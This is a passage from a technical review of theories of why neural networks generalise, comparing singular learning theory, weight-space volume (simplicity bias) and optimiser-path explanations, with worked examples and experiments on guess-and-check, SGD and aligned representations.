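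The population loss doesn't support Skalse's claim either. If the inputs take at least five different values and the true function is the constant 1, the loss behaves like a sum of five squares, one for the error in each coefficient. The squared error in the constant term contributes $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$. Each of the other four coefficients is a product that must be zero, and its square also contributes $\tfrac12$, however many weights the product contains, so $\lambda=\tfrac52$. If the true function is $x^4$, the last product must equal 1 instead of 0, but its squared error still contributes $\tfrac12$, so the total is the same. In both cases the weights can move in ten dimensions without changing the function.

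The two functions differ only in multiplicity. A product of $k$ weights that must be zero adds $k-1$ to $m$, because the valleys where each weight is zero all cross, while a product that must equal 1 adds nothing. So the constant has $m=11$ and $x^4$ has $m=7$. A higher multiplicity means the function occupies more weight space, so the theory mildly favours the constant, which is the opposite of what Skalse wanted to show. The multiplicities of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 10, 9 and 8, so the theory also favours lower powers among these functions.

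A different model does make his point. Let a learner with two weights compute

$$f(x)=a+(1+b^3)\,x^4 .$$

The model produces the zero function at $a=0$, $b=-1$. Near there, the coefficient of $x^4$ changes at a steady rate as $b$ moves, so the loss is an ordinary two-dimensional bowl and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 1. The model produces $x^4$ at $a=0$, $b=0$, where the coefficient changes only with the cube of $b$. The loss there behaves like $a^2+b^6$, which gives $\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac16=\tfrac23$, so the more complicated function has the lower learning coefficient. To keep the coefficient of $x^4$ within 0.001 of its target, $b$ must stay within about 0.0003 of −1 for the zero function but only within 0.1 of 0 for $x^4$. Hoogland's objection that the original example has the same symmetries everywhere doesn't apply here, because this flatness occurs only at $b=0$.

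Suppose the repaired model is trained on a single example, with input 0 and answer 0. The training loss is $a^2$, so the valley is flat along $b$. If $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, the coefficient of $x^4$ is within 0.001 of 1 about 6.7% of the time, but within 0.001 of 0 only about 0.02% of the time. A randomly chosen model that fits the data is therefore about 300 times as likely to be close to $x^4$ as to the zero function. A model that computes $a+bx^4$ has the same training landscape but no such preference, so the preference comes from the parameter-function map.

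Murfet accepted the general point in his comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He wrote that the learning coefficient measures how much complexity a particular model needs to represent a distribution, not an intrinsic complexity of the function. He then separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is how models with more weights than data can generalise at all. A standard approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises a model with $d$ weights by $\tfrac d2\log n$, where $n$ is the number of data points. By this measure, a network with 500,000 weights should generalise very poorly. Singular learning theory replaces $\tfrac d2$ with $\lambda$, which may be much smaller. Murfet thought this came close to answering the question, though he had doubts about asymptotics and about whether trained networks resemble Bayesian ones.

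His other question is why neural networks, out of all possible overparameterised models, do well on real data. For a Bayesian learner, the theory gives an expected loss on new data of roughly

$$L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the best available solution and $\nu$ is another quantity that the theory defines, the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why these three numbers are small for neural networks on natural datasets. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction of the problem, but he thought that studying the parameter-function map would get closer to an answer. The repaired polynomial supports him for small datasets, though only as a demonstration of what could happen, since nobody uses a network like that.

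### Counting the weights behind each function

The rival account starts from the probability $P(f)$ that a network computes the function $f$ when its weights are random. If we keep only the functions that fit the training set perfectly, their relative probabilities don't change. The posterior is

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $S$ is the training set and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit it. A function that was a thousand times as likely as another before training is still a thousand times as likely afterwards, provided that both fit. This calculation is exact for any number of examples. It also includes the total volume of each function's weights, which the asymptotic formula relegates to its constant term.

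The account then works only if simple functions occupy much more volume in weight space than complex ones. One reason to expect this is that, in Hoogland's example of a line with kinks, an unused unit's switching point can move without changing the function. Skalse makes the stronger claim that the number of weight settings that produce a function falls exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description, called its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so experimenters use the size of a compressed file as a substitute.

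*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tests whether training preserves this bias. For each experiment, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class training set, stopping each run when the network first made no training errors. They recorded how each network labelled a fixed test set and counted how often each complete list of labels appeared. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training set would produce the same lists. They used several types of network, on tasks that included classifying handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

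The functions' posterior probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of functions, mostly with few errors, dominated both the posterior and the results of training. Within that fraction, how often SGD found a function correlated well with the function's estimated probability. Changing the optimiser or the batch size made a slight but measurable difference, though changing the learning rate could cancel the effect of batch size. This is evidence that volume in the loss landscape mostly explains which functions networks learn, and that the optimiser's path explains less.

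Approximations weaken the comparison. The researchers couldn't estimate the posterior by drawing random weights until enough of them fitted the data, so they calculated it for infinitely wide networks, and for the usual classification loss they needed a further approximation. They also mention a study that sampled finite networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD. Experiments that sample small networks directly avoid the infinite-width approximation.

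### Changing the bias without changing the landscape

A correlation between random and trained networks doesn't prove that simplicity bias makes them generalise. To test that, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias. They used fully connected networks that learn functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The networks have ten layers of 40 units, each applying $\tanh$, a smooth S-shaped function. Increasing the spread of the initial random weights makes these networks more chaotic and weakens their preference for simple functions. The researchers compared standard deviations of 1 and 8 on a scale they call $\sigma_w$.

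With $\sigma_w=1$, the probability of a function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complicated. Even a slightly weaker bias would make complex functions much more likely as a group. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, functions of complexity 100 would together be $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

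With $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but so many of the $2^{128}$ possible functions are complicated that, together, the complicated ones were more likely. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, from 1,000 random starts, until they made no training errors. On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w=8$ made significantly more mistakes on the other 64 inputs than those with $\sigma_w=1$. They usually learned functions more complicated than the target, while the networks with $\sigma_w=1$ most often learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

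This experiment is hard to explain on the bare-loss reading. The architecture, training examples and loss function were the same for both values of $\sigma_w$, so the loss at every setting of the weights was also the same. Only the distribution of the starting weights changed, and the networks generalised differently. The volume reading can explain the result if that distribution is its prior, and the path reading can explain it because the runs started in different places. Both explanations need something besides the loss surface.

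The volume explanation also makes a numerical prediction. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $n$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With 64 examples, a function wrong on 10% of inputs fits them all about 0.1% of the time, while one wrong on one input in 128 does so about 60% of the time. Mingard and colleagues multiplied these probabilities by the prior probability of each level of complexity. The resulting predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that SGD found, for several targets and training set sizes.

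But two networks can learn equally complicated functions without learning the same one. The 1,000 starts led to many different functions, as expected when $2^{64}$ functions fit the data. The theory therefore predicts what kind of function networks will share more reliably than it predicts whether they will agree on each input. It doesn't predict which features they use, because $P(f)$ combines all the weight settings that produce a function, regardless of how they compute it.

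The researchers found a similar pattern with images. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, or on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, made more errors when $\sigma_w$ was larger. They could not repeat the full Bayesian calculation on systems this big, so their explanation relies partly on analogy. With another common type of unit, the ReLU, changing $\sigma_w$ barely affected the bias. The researchers claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own, in particular by learning features, and they think this probably helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

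### Guarantees for networks chosen at random

If a small network (the teacher) could produce the correct labels, a randomly chosen large network (the student) that fits the training data will usually generalise. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved this for classification into two classes in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They choose the student by "guess and check", drawing random weights until one draw labels every training example correctly.

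Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a single draw computes the same function as the teacher. Such a draw always fits the training set, so the procedure needs about $1/\tilde p$ draws at most. It is as if we had written down a list of $1/\tilde p$ functions before seeing any data and then picked the first one that fitted. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $N$ random examples with a probability of at most $e^{-\epsilon N}$. If $N$ is large enough, probably no bad function on the list survives. The exact theorem guarantees an error below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

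$$N>\frac{-\log\tilde p+3\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The remaining step is to show that $\tilde p$ isn't too small. If each weight can take one of $Q$ values, including zero, a student can use a few of its units to copy the teacher and set the outgoing weights of its spare units to zero. The incoming weights of the spare units then don't affect the output, so very many settings of the student's weights compute the teacher's function.

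For example, suppose the teacher and student each have 1,000 inputs and 16 possible values for each weight. The teacher has five hidden units and the student has 1,000, which gives the student about a million weights. The bound guarantees an error below 10%, with 99% probability, from about 167,000 examples. A classical bound based on the number of functions the student could express would require about 28 million. Doubling the student's width raises the first figure only to about 194,000.

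The theorem also implies a form of universality, but only in the students' outputs. If two students each have an error below 10%, they disagree on fewer than 20% of inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. This holds even for students with different architectures, as long as each contains a small teacher for the same task. As the volume reading proposes, the students agree because of how much weight space simple solutions occupy.

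The theorem also depends on a small teacher existing, which is an assumption about the data. It gives no guarantee unless the training set is large compared with the teacher, though the set can be small compared with the student. The worked example has six times as many weights as training examples, so the theorem still covers some of the limited-data regime.

Other results limit how far this explains trained networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a model represents one matrix as a product of several others. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the factors become wider, and that gradient descent can do better. They believe this is the first proof of a case where guess and check is inferior. They also proved that guess and check improves as the number of factors grows,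 and their experiments confirmed this contrast between widening the factors and adding more of them.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for small teachers, which also weakens slowly with width and sets an upper limit on the error without predicting how the error changes below that limit. But the result for wide factors is still a problem for the view that volume explains everything. As Skalse points out, larger neural networks usually perform better on new data. If random solutions get worse with width in ordinary networks too, gradient descent must be finding unusually good ones, and the path reading would have to explain why.

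## Networks simple enough to solve exactly

A model whose solutions are all known helps show how gradient descent could lead separate runs to the same internal features. The usual choice is a linear network, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The whole network then computes a single matrix, but training still adjusts the layers separately, and the loss landscape has long curved valleys of equally good solutions. Simon and colleagues compare the role of simple models like this in the theory to that of the hydrogen atom in physics.

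### Adding two numbers

Suppose a network has to output $x_1+x_2$. Its two hidden units have activations $ax_1$ and $bx_2$, and its output weights are $1/a$ and $1/b$. The output is correct for any nonzero $a$ and $b$, but the hidden layer depends on their ratio. If $a$ is ten times $b$, the layer responds ten times as strongly to a change in $x_1$ as to the same change in $x_2$.

Now suppose we want the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If each hidden unit handles one input, the smallest possible sum is 4, at $a=b=1$. A unit that computes $c(x_1+x_2)$, with an output weight of $1/c$, does better. Its sum is $2c^2+1/c^2$, which falls to $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, when $c^2=1/\sqrt2$. No network has a smaller sum. The two units can share this job in different proportions, but in every network that reaches the minimum, the dot product of the activations for two inputs $x$ and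 $x'$ is

$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)(x_1'+x_2')}{\sqrt2}.$$

All these networks therefore have the same geometry and represent only the sum. The input (1, −1) produces no activation in them, whereas the network with $a=b=1$ responds to it as strongly as to (1, 1).

The networks agree because training favors some solutions over others with equal loss. Weight decay, a common training method, does this by adding a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. If we count this penalty as part of the loss, the landscape does determine the representation, but only because of the added penalty.

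This preference makes networks agree even when the data are too scarce to determine the right function. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. Any function of the form $x_1+kx_2$ fits it, but all the networks with the smallest weights compute $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. They give the same output for every input and have the same hidden geometry, although none of them computes the right function.

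### When function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every global minimum of a two-layer linear network with squared error. Their result holds for any training set, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. At most of these minima the hidden layer can take almost any form. To show this, they chose weights that made the plotted activations form an elephant without changing the network's output.

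The training data determine the geometry of the activations, meaning how similar they are to one another, only in special cases. They do so, for example, in solutions with the smallest squared weights and in solutions that minimise the squared activations plus the squared output weights. These two kinds of solution have the same geometry if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but otherwise they can differ. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get an imperfect similarity score even if the data determine the geometry of each.

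Identical representations can also belong to different functions. For example, a hidden layer that holds $x_1$ and $x_2$ can feed an output of $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended more on the kind of solution each came from than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Braun and colleagues also studied which solutions are most robust to noise, and found that noise in the weights constrains the hidden layer. An error in an output weight matters more when the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight matters more when the output weight after it is large. With suitably scaled noise, the solutions whose loss rises least are exactly those with the smallest sum of squared activations and squared output weights. Requiring good performance on a second dataset doesn't constrain the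 hidden layer much, and neither does noise in the inputs, because its effect on the loss depends only on the matrix the whole network computes.

They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They could rearrange its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. Changing the hidden layer in ways that preserved the function exactly usually made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. This suggests that pressure for robust weights could produce shared representations, but the analysis doesn't show that any training method applies that pressure.

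### How noise moves weights along a valley

SGD can apply a similar pressure, because it estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two weights. The network outputs $w_2w_1x$, and the correct answer is $x$ plus random noise. Every point on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ minimizes the average loss.

Suppose the network's error on one example is $r=y-w_2w_1x$. With squared error and a learning rate of $\eta$ (the size of the steps), one step of SGD changes $w_1$ to $w_1+kw_2$ and $w_2$ to $w_2+kw_1$, where $k=2\eta rx$. Squaring and subtracting gives

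$$w_1'^2-w_2'^2=(1-k^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2),$$

where the primes mark the new weights. The sign of $k$ has no effect, so positive and negative errors both shrink the difference between the squares. On the curve, the squares are equal only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the runs settled at these two points. With the learning rate of 0.01 used in these runs, $k^2$ averages about 0.0004 on the curve, so the difference halves roughly every 1,700 steps. A learning rate ten times smaller would make this take a hundred times as long. With infinitely small steps, the difference would never change.

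*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) develops a general theory of this drift for very small learning rates $\eta$. Noise knocks the weights slightly up the sides of the valley, and the slope pushes them back. If the valley gets wider in one direction, the slope also pushes them slightly that way. These small movements add up over about $1/\eta^2$ steps.

The direction of the drift depends on the kind of noise. With label noise, a fresh random error added to the correct answer at every step, the drift lowers the sum of the valley's curvatures. With noise that is equally strong in every direction, the weights also wander at random, and the drift lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures instead. For example, if the curvatures are 1 and 9 at one place in a valley and 4 and 4 at another, the second place has the smaller sum (8 versus 10), but the first has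 the smaller product (9 versus 16). The two kinds of noise can therefore push the weights in opposite directions on the same landscape.

In the network that adds two numbers, label noise would have much the same effect as weight decay. If the inputs are independently 1 or −1, the sum of the curvatures is proportional to the sum of the squared input weights plus twice the sum of the squared output weights. The drift stops only at networks whose hidden layer represents just $x_1+x_2$.

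### A theorem about aligned representations

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe the drift by adding a term to the loss. To a first approximation, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ moves as though it were taking infinitely small steps downhill on

$$F(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_B\big\|\nabla \ell_B(w)\big\|^2,$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss on a random batch $B$ and $\mathbb E_B$ is the average over batches. The extra term is large where the gradients of individual batches are large, even if they cancel on average. They call $F$ the entropic loss, by analogy with forces in physics that arise from random motion.

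*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) is based on this function. Its model is a deep linear network between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger architecture. The correct answers are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Two such networks can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and each can receive the same inputs through a different invertible transformation. The theorem applies to the solutions with the lowest average loss and, among those, the smallest extra term. At these solutions, every hidden layer of one network has the same geometry as every hidden layer of the other, up to an overall scale.

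Almost none of the other global minima are aligned in this way, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix can be undone in the next layer by its inverse. The proof uses the same kind of change. Scaling up the activations in one layer makes the gradients of some weights larger and those of others smaller, and the extra term is lowest where these two effects balance. In the example with two weights, this happens when $w_1^2=w_2^2$.

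Ziyin and Chuang list several conditions that break the result. Infinitely small steps break it because the drift disappears and each network keeps a trace of its starting weights. The networks may also fail to align if one stops at a saddle point, if each sees features that the other doesn't, or if the best solution is too sharply curved for SGD to settle there. Noise that depends on the input breaks it too. Transforming the inputs doesn't break the result, but they predict that transforming the answers would. Nobody had tested that prediction when they wrote.

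The result also fails under weight decay, which seems to conflict with the example of adding two numbers. Suppose two networks must output both $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the second receives $16x_2$ instead of $x_2$. With the smallest possible weights, the first network's hidden layer represents $(x_1,x_2)$ and the second's represents $(x_1,4x_2)$, apart from a rotation. If the inputs are independently 1 or −1, their CKA score is about 0.75. If the solution is instead determined by noise that is equally strong in both outputs, both networks represent $(x_1,x_2)$, up to rotation and scale. Networks trained from different seeds on the same inputs agree in either case, so weight decay can explain agreement between seeds but not between networks that receive the data in different forms.

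Ziyin and colleagues tested the theorem by training pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits, with a random transformation of the inputs for each network. They report that every pair of layers became perfectly aligned, and they show a similar result for networks with tanh units. But perfect alignment between all layers also shows how artificial the model is. In the linear solution, the middle layers only rotate and rescale their input, and the first and last layers perform the rest of the computation. The result therefore can't show whether real networks would build the same sequence of features or the same circuits.

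### Whether a modified landscape is still the landscape

A supporter of the landscape proposal could reply that the entropic loss $F$ is also a function of the weights, so the drift is just movement downhill on another landscape. This description is useful because it lets Ziyin and Chuang work out where SGD should end from the shape of $F$, without following any particular run.

But $F$ contains information that the original landscape doesn't. It depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the gradients for individual examples, which the average loss doesn't determine.

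A larger version of Arditi and colleagues' example shows that SGD can learn different features on the same loss landscape. A network with two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, must reproduce its input, but its training targets contain noise. The population loss is the squared size of $W_2W_1-I$ plus the total variance of the noise, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Moving some of the noise from one output to another, without changing the total variance, leaves the loss the same at every setting of the weights but changes the first layer that SGD learns. The theory predicts that this layer will stretch each direction by the fourth root of that direction's noise variance. If the variances are 1.6 and 0.4, it stretches the noisier direction about 1.41 times as much as the other, and if both are 1, it stretches them equally. Trained networks closely matched these predictions.

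How the weights produce the function also affects which solution SGD finds. Each layer in these networks adds a learned correction to its input, so the network can reproduce the input by making every correction zero. SGD didn't generally find this solution. But when the researchers wrote each correction matrix as a product of two matrices, which doesn't change the functions the network can compute, the corrections shrank to zero.

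The modified landscape therefore supports the broader claim that the architecture, data and optimiser together determine the representation, but not the claim that the original landscape is enough. The broader claim is the path reading, with some facts about the optimiser included in the landscape.

Another problem is that a network trained on limited data can interpolate, meaning that it makes no error on any training example. With ordinary squared error and fixed labels, the gradient for every batch is then zero. The extra term in $F$ is therefore zero at every interpolating solution, and $F$, like the original loss, has the same value at all of them. Noise may affect which solution SGD reaches, but the drift stops once SGD gets there. The alignment theorem assumes instead that the errors left at the minimum are noise unrelated to the inputs. That assumption is reasonable when data are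 abundant, or when every step uses new examples, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't hold for a network that has memorised a small training set.

Fresh label noise keeps the drift going even after a network fits the original labels. Li and colleagues proved that this lets SGD learn from a small training set in a model with $d$ inputs, of which only $\kappa$ affect the answer. Each input's coefficient is $u^2-v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are weights. With label noise, the drift moves the weights toward solutions in which most coefficients are zero. SGD can then recover the right function from almost any starting point, using a number of examples proportional to $\kappa\log d$.

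Gradient descent without this noise, starting from very large weights, needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ inputs and 1,000 examples, its expected squared error on new data is at least 90% as large as if the model always output zero. Label noise only adds a constant to the average loss, so both methods use a landscape of the same shape, but the functions they learn behave very differently on new data. The proof that training with label noise succeeds requires extremely small learning rates, and the proof that training without it fails uses a linear approximation to the model that suits very large starting weights. Ordinary training also doesn't usually add noise to the labels.

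### Starting with small weights

The starting weights can produce agreement without noise. In the example with two weights, training with infinitely small steps never changes $w_1^2-w_2^2$, so a run that starts near zero and reaches the valley must end with nearly equal squares. A two-layer linear network that starts with tiny weights and fits its data ends close to a solution with the smallest squared weights. The same happens in an interpolating network, but large starting weights leave differences between seeds. Mingard and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights changes how networks behave on new inputs. In these examples, it also determines whether the networks' representations agree, even though the landscape is the same.

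van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, propose a theory of why this might happen across architectures. They consider only two training examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. They divide the network at a hidden layer and assume that the activations for the two examples start close together. Each half of the network then acts approximately like a matrix. They also assume that the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to adjust these matrices directly. The architecture then matters only through a few effective learning rates, which they estimate from training runs. For small starting weights, the final squared distance between the activations is

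$$\|h_1-h_2\|^2=c\,\|x_1-x_2\|\,\|y_1-y_2\|,$$

where $c$ depends on the relative learning rates of the two halves. Two inputs with the same answer should therefore end up with the same activations. For large starting weights, the distance depends mostly on the inputs and the random start.

With two constants fitted for each network, the theory closely matched how activations changed during training in networks with several architectures and types of unit. But the architecture mattered if the network wasn't flexible enough. One task had two yes-or-no inputs, and the correct answer was yes if exactly one input was yes. Two of the four possible input combinations therefore had the answer yes, and two had the answer no. In a network with 20 layers, the activations for each pair of combinations with the same answer merged, as predicted, but in a network with two layers this happened for only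 one pair.

The theory also treats each pair of examples in isolation, which can give the wrong distances when there are other examples. If $c=1$, it predicts a squared distance of 1 between the activations for (0, 0) and (1, 0) in the network that adds two numbers. The solution with the smallest weights has a squared distance of about 0.71. On a full set of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual distances correlated at 0.70 after an adjustment to make the predictions more geometrically consistent. Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that they have no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets. The theory also describes only the training examples, so it doesn't explain why networks would agree on new inputs.

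A nonlinear version of the addition problem shows that small starting weights can matter even when units switch on and off. If $R(z)=\max(0,z)$, then

$$x_1+x_2=R(x_1+x_2)-R(-x_1-x_2),$$

but four units can compute the same sum by handling $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, studied this choice for any linear function of the inputs. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many different hidden layers give exactly the right output. SGD would stay at any of them if it started there, because all the gradients are zero. But they proved that, with high probability, SGD from sufficiently small starting weights brings every unit close to the direction of the correct function or its exact opposite, as in the formula with two units.

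This happens because the network's output is almost zero at first. The correct answers then pull every unit toward one of the two directions, and the pull doesn't depend on where the unit currently points. The units line up before they become strong enough to fit the data, and the proof shows they stay lined up as they grow. The two directions are distributed differently among the units for different seeds, but the dot products between activations should be nearly the same, so the networks can have similar representations without matching unit by unit.

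The theorem assumes that the inputs are normally distributed. It requires roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ training examples for an error of size $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the input dimension. Ordinary linear regression could recover the correct function from that much data, so SGD selects the hidden layer here, not the function.

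## Experiments that find solutions without gradient descent

Guess and check, the procedure in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, draws random weights until a network fits the training set. It therefore finds each kind of solution in proportion to the volume of weight space that solution occupies. If volume alone explains what networks learn, networks found this way should do about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

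The procedure is simple but very slow. A network that guessed at random between two classes would label all 16 images in a set correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 in a larger set about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 images by chance would take about $10^{30}$ attempts. Experimenters have therefore either kept the training sets tiny or borrowed methods from physics that estimate volumes without relying on chance to find solutions.

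### Guess and check on a handful of images

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. All 13 did far better on new images than a linear model, which the researchers attributed largely to the geometry of the loss. But an optimiser that moves through weight space step by step follows a path even without gradients, so the path may also have affected the results.

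In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis and ran a purer test using guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets held between 2 and 32 images from two classes of either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or CIFAR-10 photographs. The same network could fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so bad solutions existed. Yet the networks found by guess and check were much better than linear models, and Chiang and colleagues reported that they performed very similarly to networks trained with SGD.

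That similarity depends on how one compares the networks. LeNet's units compute $\max(0,z)$, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 multiplies the network's outputs by 10. This doesn't change how the network classifies any image, but it changes the loss a great deal. For two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the other's. If $m$ is 1, the multiplication reduces the loss from 0.31 to about 0.00005. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled every layer to a standard size before calculating the loss, and compared randomly drawn networks with trained ones only when their rescaled losses fell in the same narrow range.

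In a talk about the work, Chiang acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses. This is a large concession because volume is supposed to explain which solutions a learner reaches, yet SGD reaches solutions with low rescaled loss even though they take up little of the volume. The matching leaves this out of the comparison.

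For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes near the best solution so far. Both gave test accuracy similar to SGD's, which supports the claim that networks can generalise without gradients. Chiang rightly concedes in the slides that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves by small steps from a starting point can favour solutions that are easy to reach over solutions that occupy a large volume.

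### Giving gradient descent a better start

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. When the weights start between −1 and 1, the network's outputs are very large. As soon as SGD gets the training images right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so training practically stops when the network has only just learned to separate the two classes.

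They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard scheme that adjusts the size of the starting weights to each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and check's average did not change, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels a network predicts.

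This is harder for the volume reading to explain than Mingard and colleagues' experiment with different starting weights. Changing the scale of the weights in their tanh networks changed the probabilities of different functions, so volume could explain the effect. Here, drawing the weights from −0.2 to 0.2 instead of −1 to 1 leaves the probability of every classification the same. SGD nevertheless classified new images considerably better with the smaller range, even though the architecture, the images, the loss and the volume of each classification were unchanged.

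Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already made no training errors, but their loss wasn't zero, so SGD could still change their weights. Test accuracy improved in almost all cases, and the final networks looked no different from those SGD produced from an ordinary start. SGD could therefore reach the good solutions from the typical ones, but it didn't need a special starting point to find them.

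Volume still explains a good deal. Random networks that fitted 16 images were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that ignored the images. So the architecture provides a useful bias on its own, and SGD removes nearly four fifths of the remaining errors.

A fair test should arguably compare networks with the same loss, as Chiang and colleagues did. Peleg and Hein found this essentially impossible with properly initialized networks, because SGD and guess and check reached such different losses. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the training images, the losses overlapped, and SGD was still more accurate than guess and check at the same loss.

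Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights, which was to divide by the Frobenius norm of each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). This can mislead when networks differ in width. A layer that merely copies 10 numbers has a norm of about 3.2, and one that copies 100 numbers has a norm of 10, although neither stretches its input. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by a measure of how sharply it responds to small changes in the image. As random networks of a given loss became wider, they became more accurate under the first method but less accurate under the second. Since the choice of method reverses the conclusion, Peleg and Hein based their main results on average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on that choice.

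By that measure, width helped SGD and made little difference to guess and check. This held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network (a design in which layers add corrections to their input), on digits and on photographs of birds and ships. The probability that a random network fitted the training set also did not change with width. Extra depth made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. For matrix factorisation, by contrast, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. It therefore seems unwise to expect one rule for how volume changes with network size.

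When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and did well on new ones. The same weights would also have fitted any 16 or 32 of those images, so good solutions existed for these smaller training sets too, but SGD didn't find them with so few images.

### Measuring volume at a given loss

Physicists have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a given energy. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as the energy. For each combination of training loss and test performance, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with that combination. This let them compare, at each training loss, the test performance with the most volume and the test performance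 SGD achieved.

On a task with 40 training points in two spirals, the high-volume networks classified new points much more accurately than networks trained with SGD in all eight experiments. They also did better at predicting house prices from 730 examples, recognising digits from 250, and classifying CIFAR-10 images with a ten-layer residual network trained on 2,500 images. On a task about the electronic properties of polymers, where only the last part of a pretrained language model could change, the high-volume networks did slightly better than the SGD-trained networks or about as well. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found a similar advantage in small networks.

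Wide networks were the exception. Yang and colleagues compared widths of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on a version of the spiral task in which the network predicts a number. The advantage of the high-volume networks shrank as the width increased and vanished at 1,000, when the network had over a million weights. Here they compared the high-volume networks with networks trained by Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, because plain SGD did much worse. They found a similar trend on the houses, digits and polymers.

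These results contradict Peleg and Hein's less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues' digit network had 362 weights for 250 training images, fewer than 1.5 per image. The LeNet in the earlier experiments had more than 300 weights per image even with the largest training set. With so little spare capacity, the digit network may have few ways to fit the training data and still generalize badly, in which case its typical solution would have to be fairly good. In both sets of experiments, making the networks wider shifted the comparison in favour of gradient methods.

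The two groups also asked different questions. Guess and check accepts any network with no training errors, and most of the volume lies among networks that only just qualify. Yang and colleagues asked which networks are typical at a much lower loss. The typical network with no training errors may be mediocre while the typical network at that lower loss is good. In that case, volume would explain what a network is likely to be like once training reaches a low loss, but not why training gets there.

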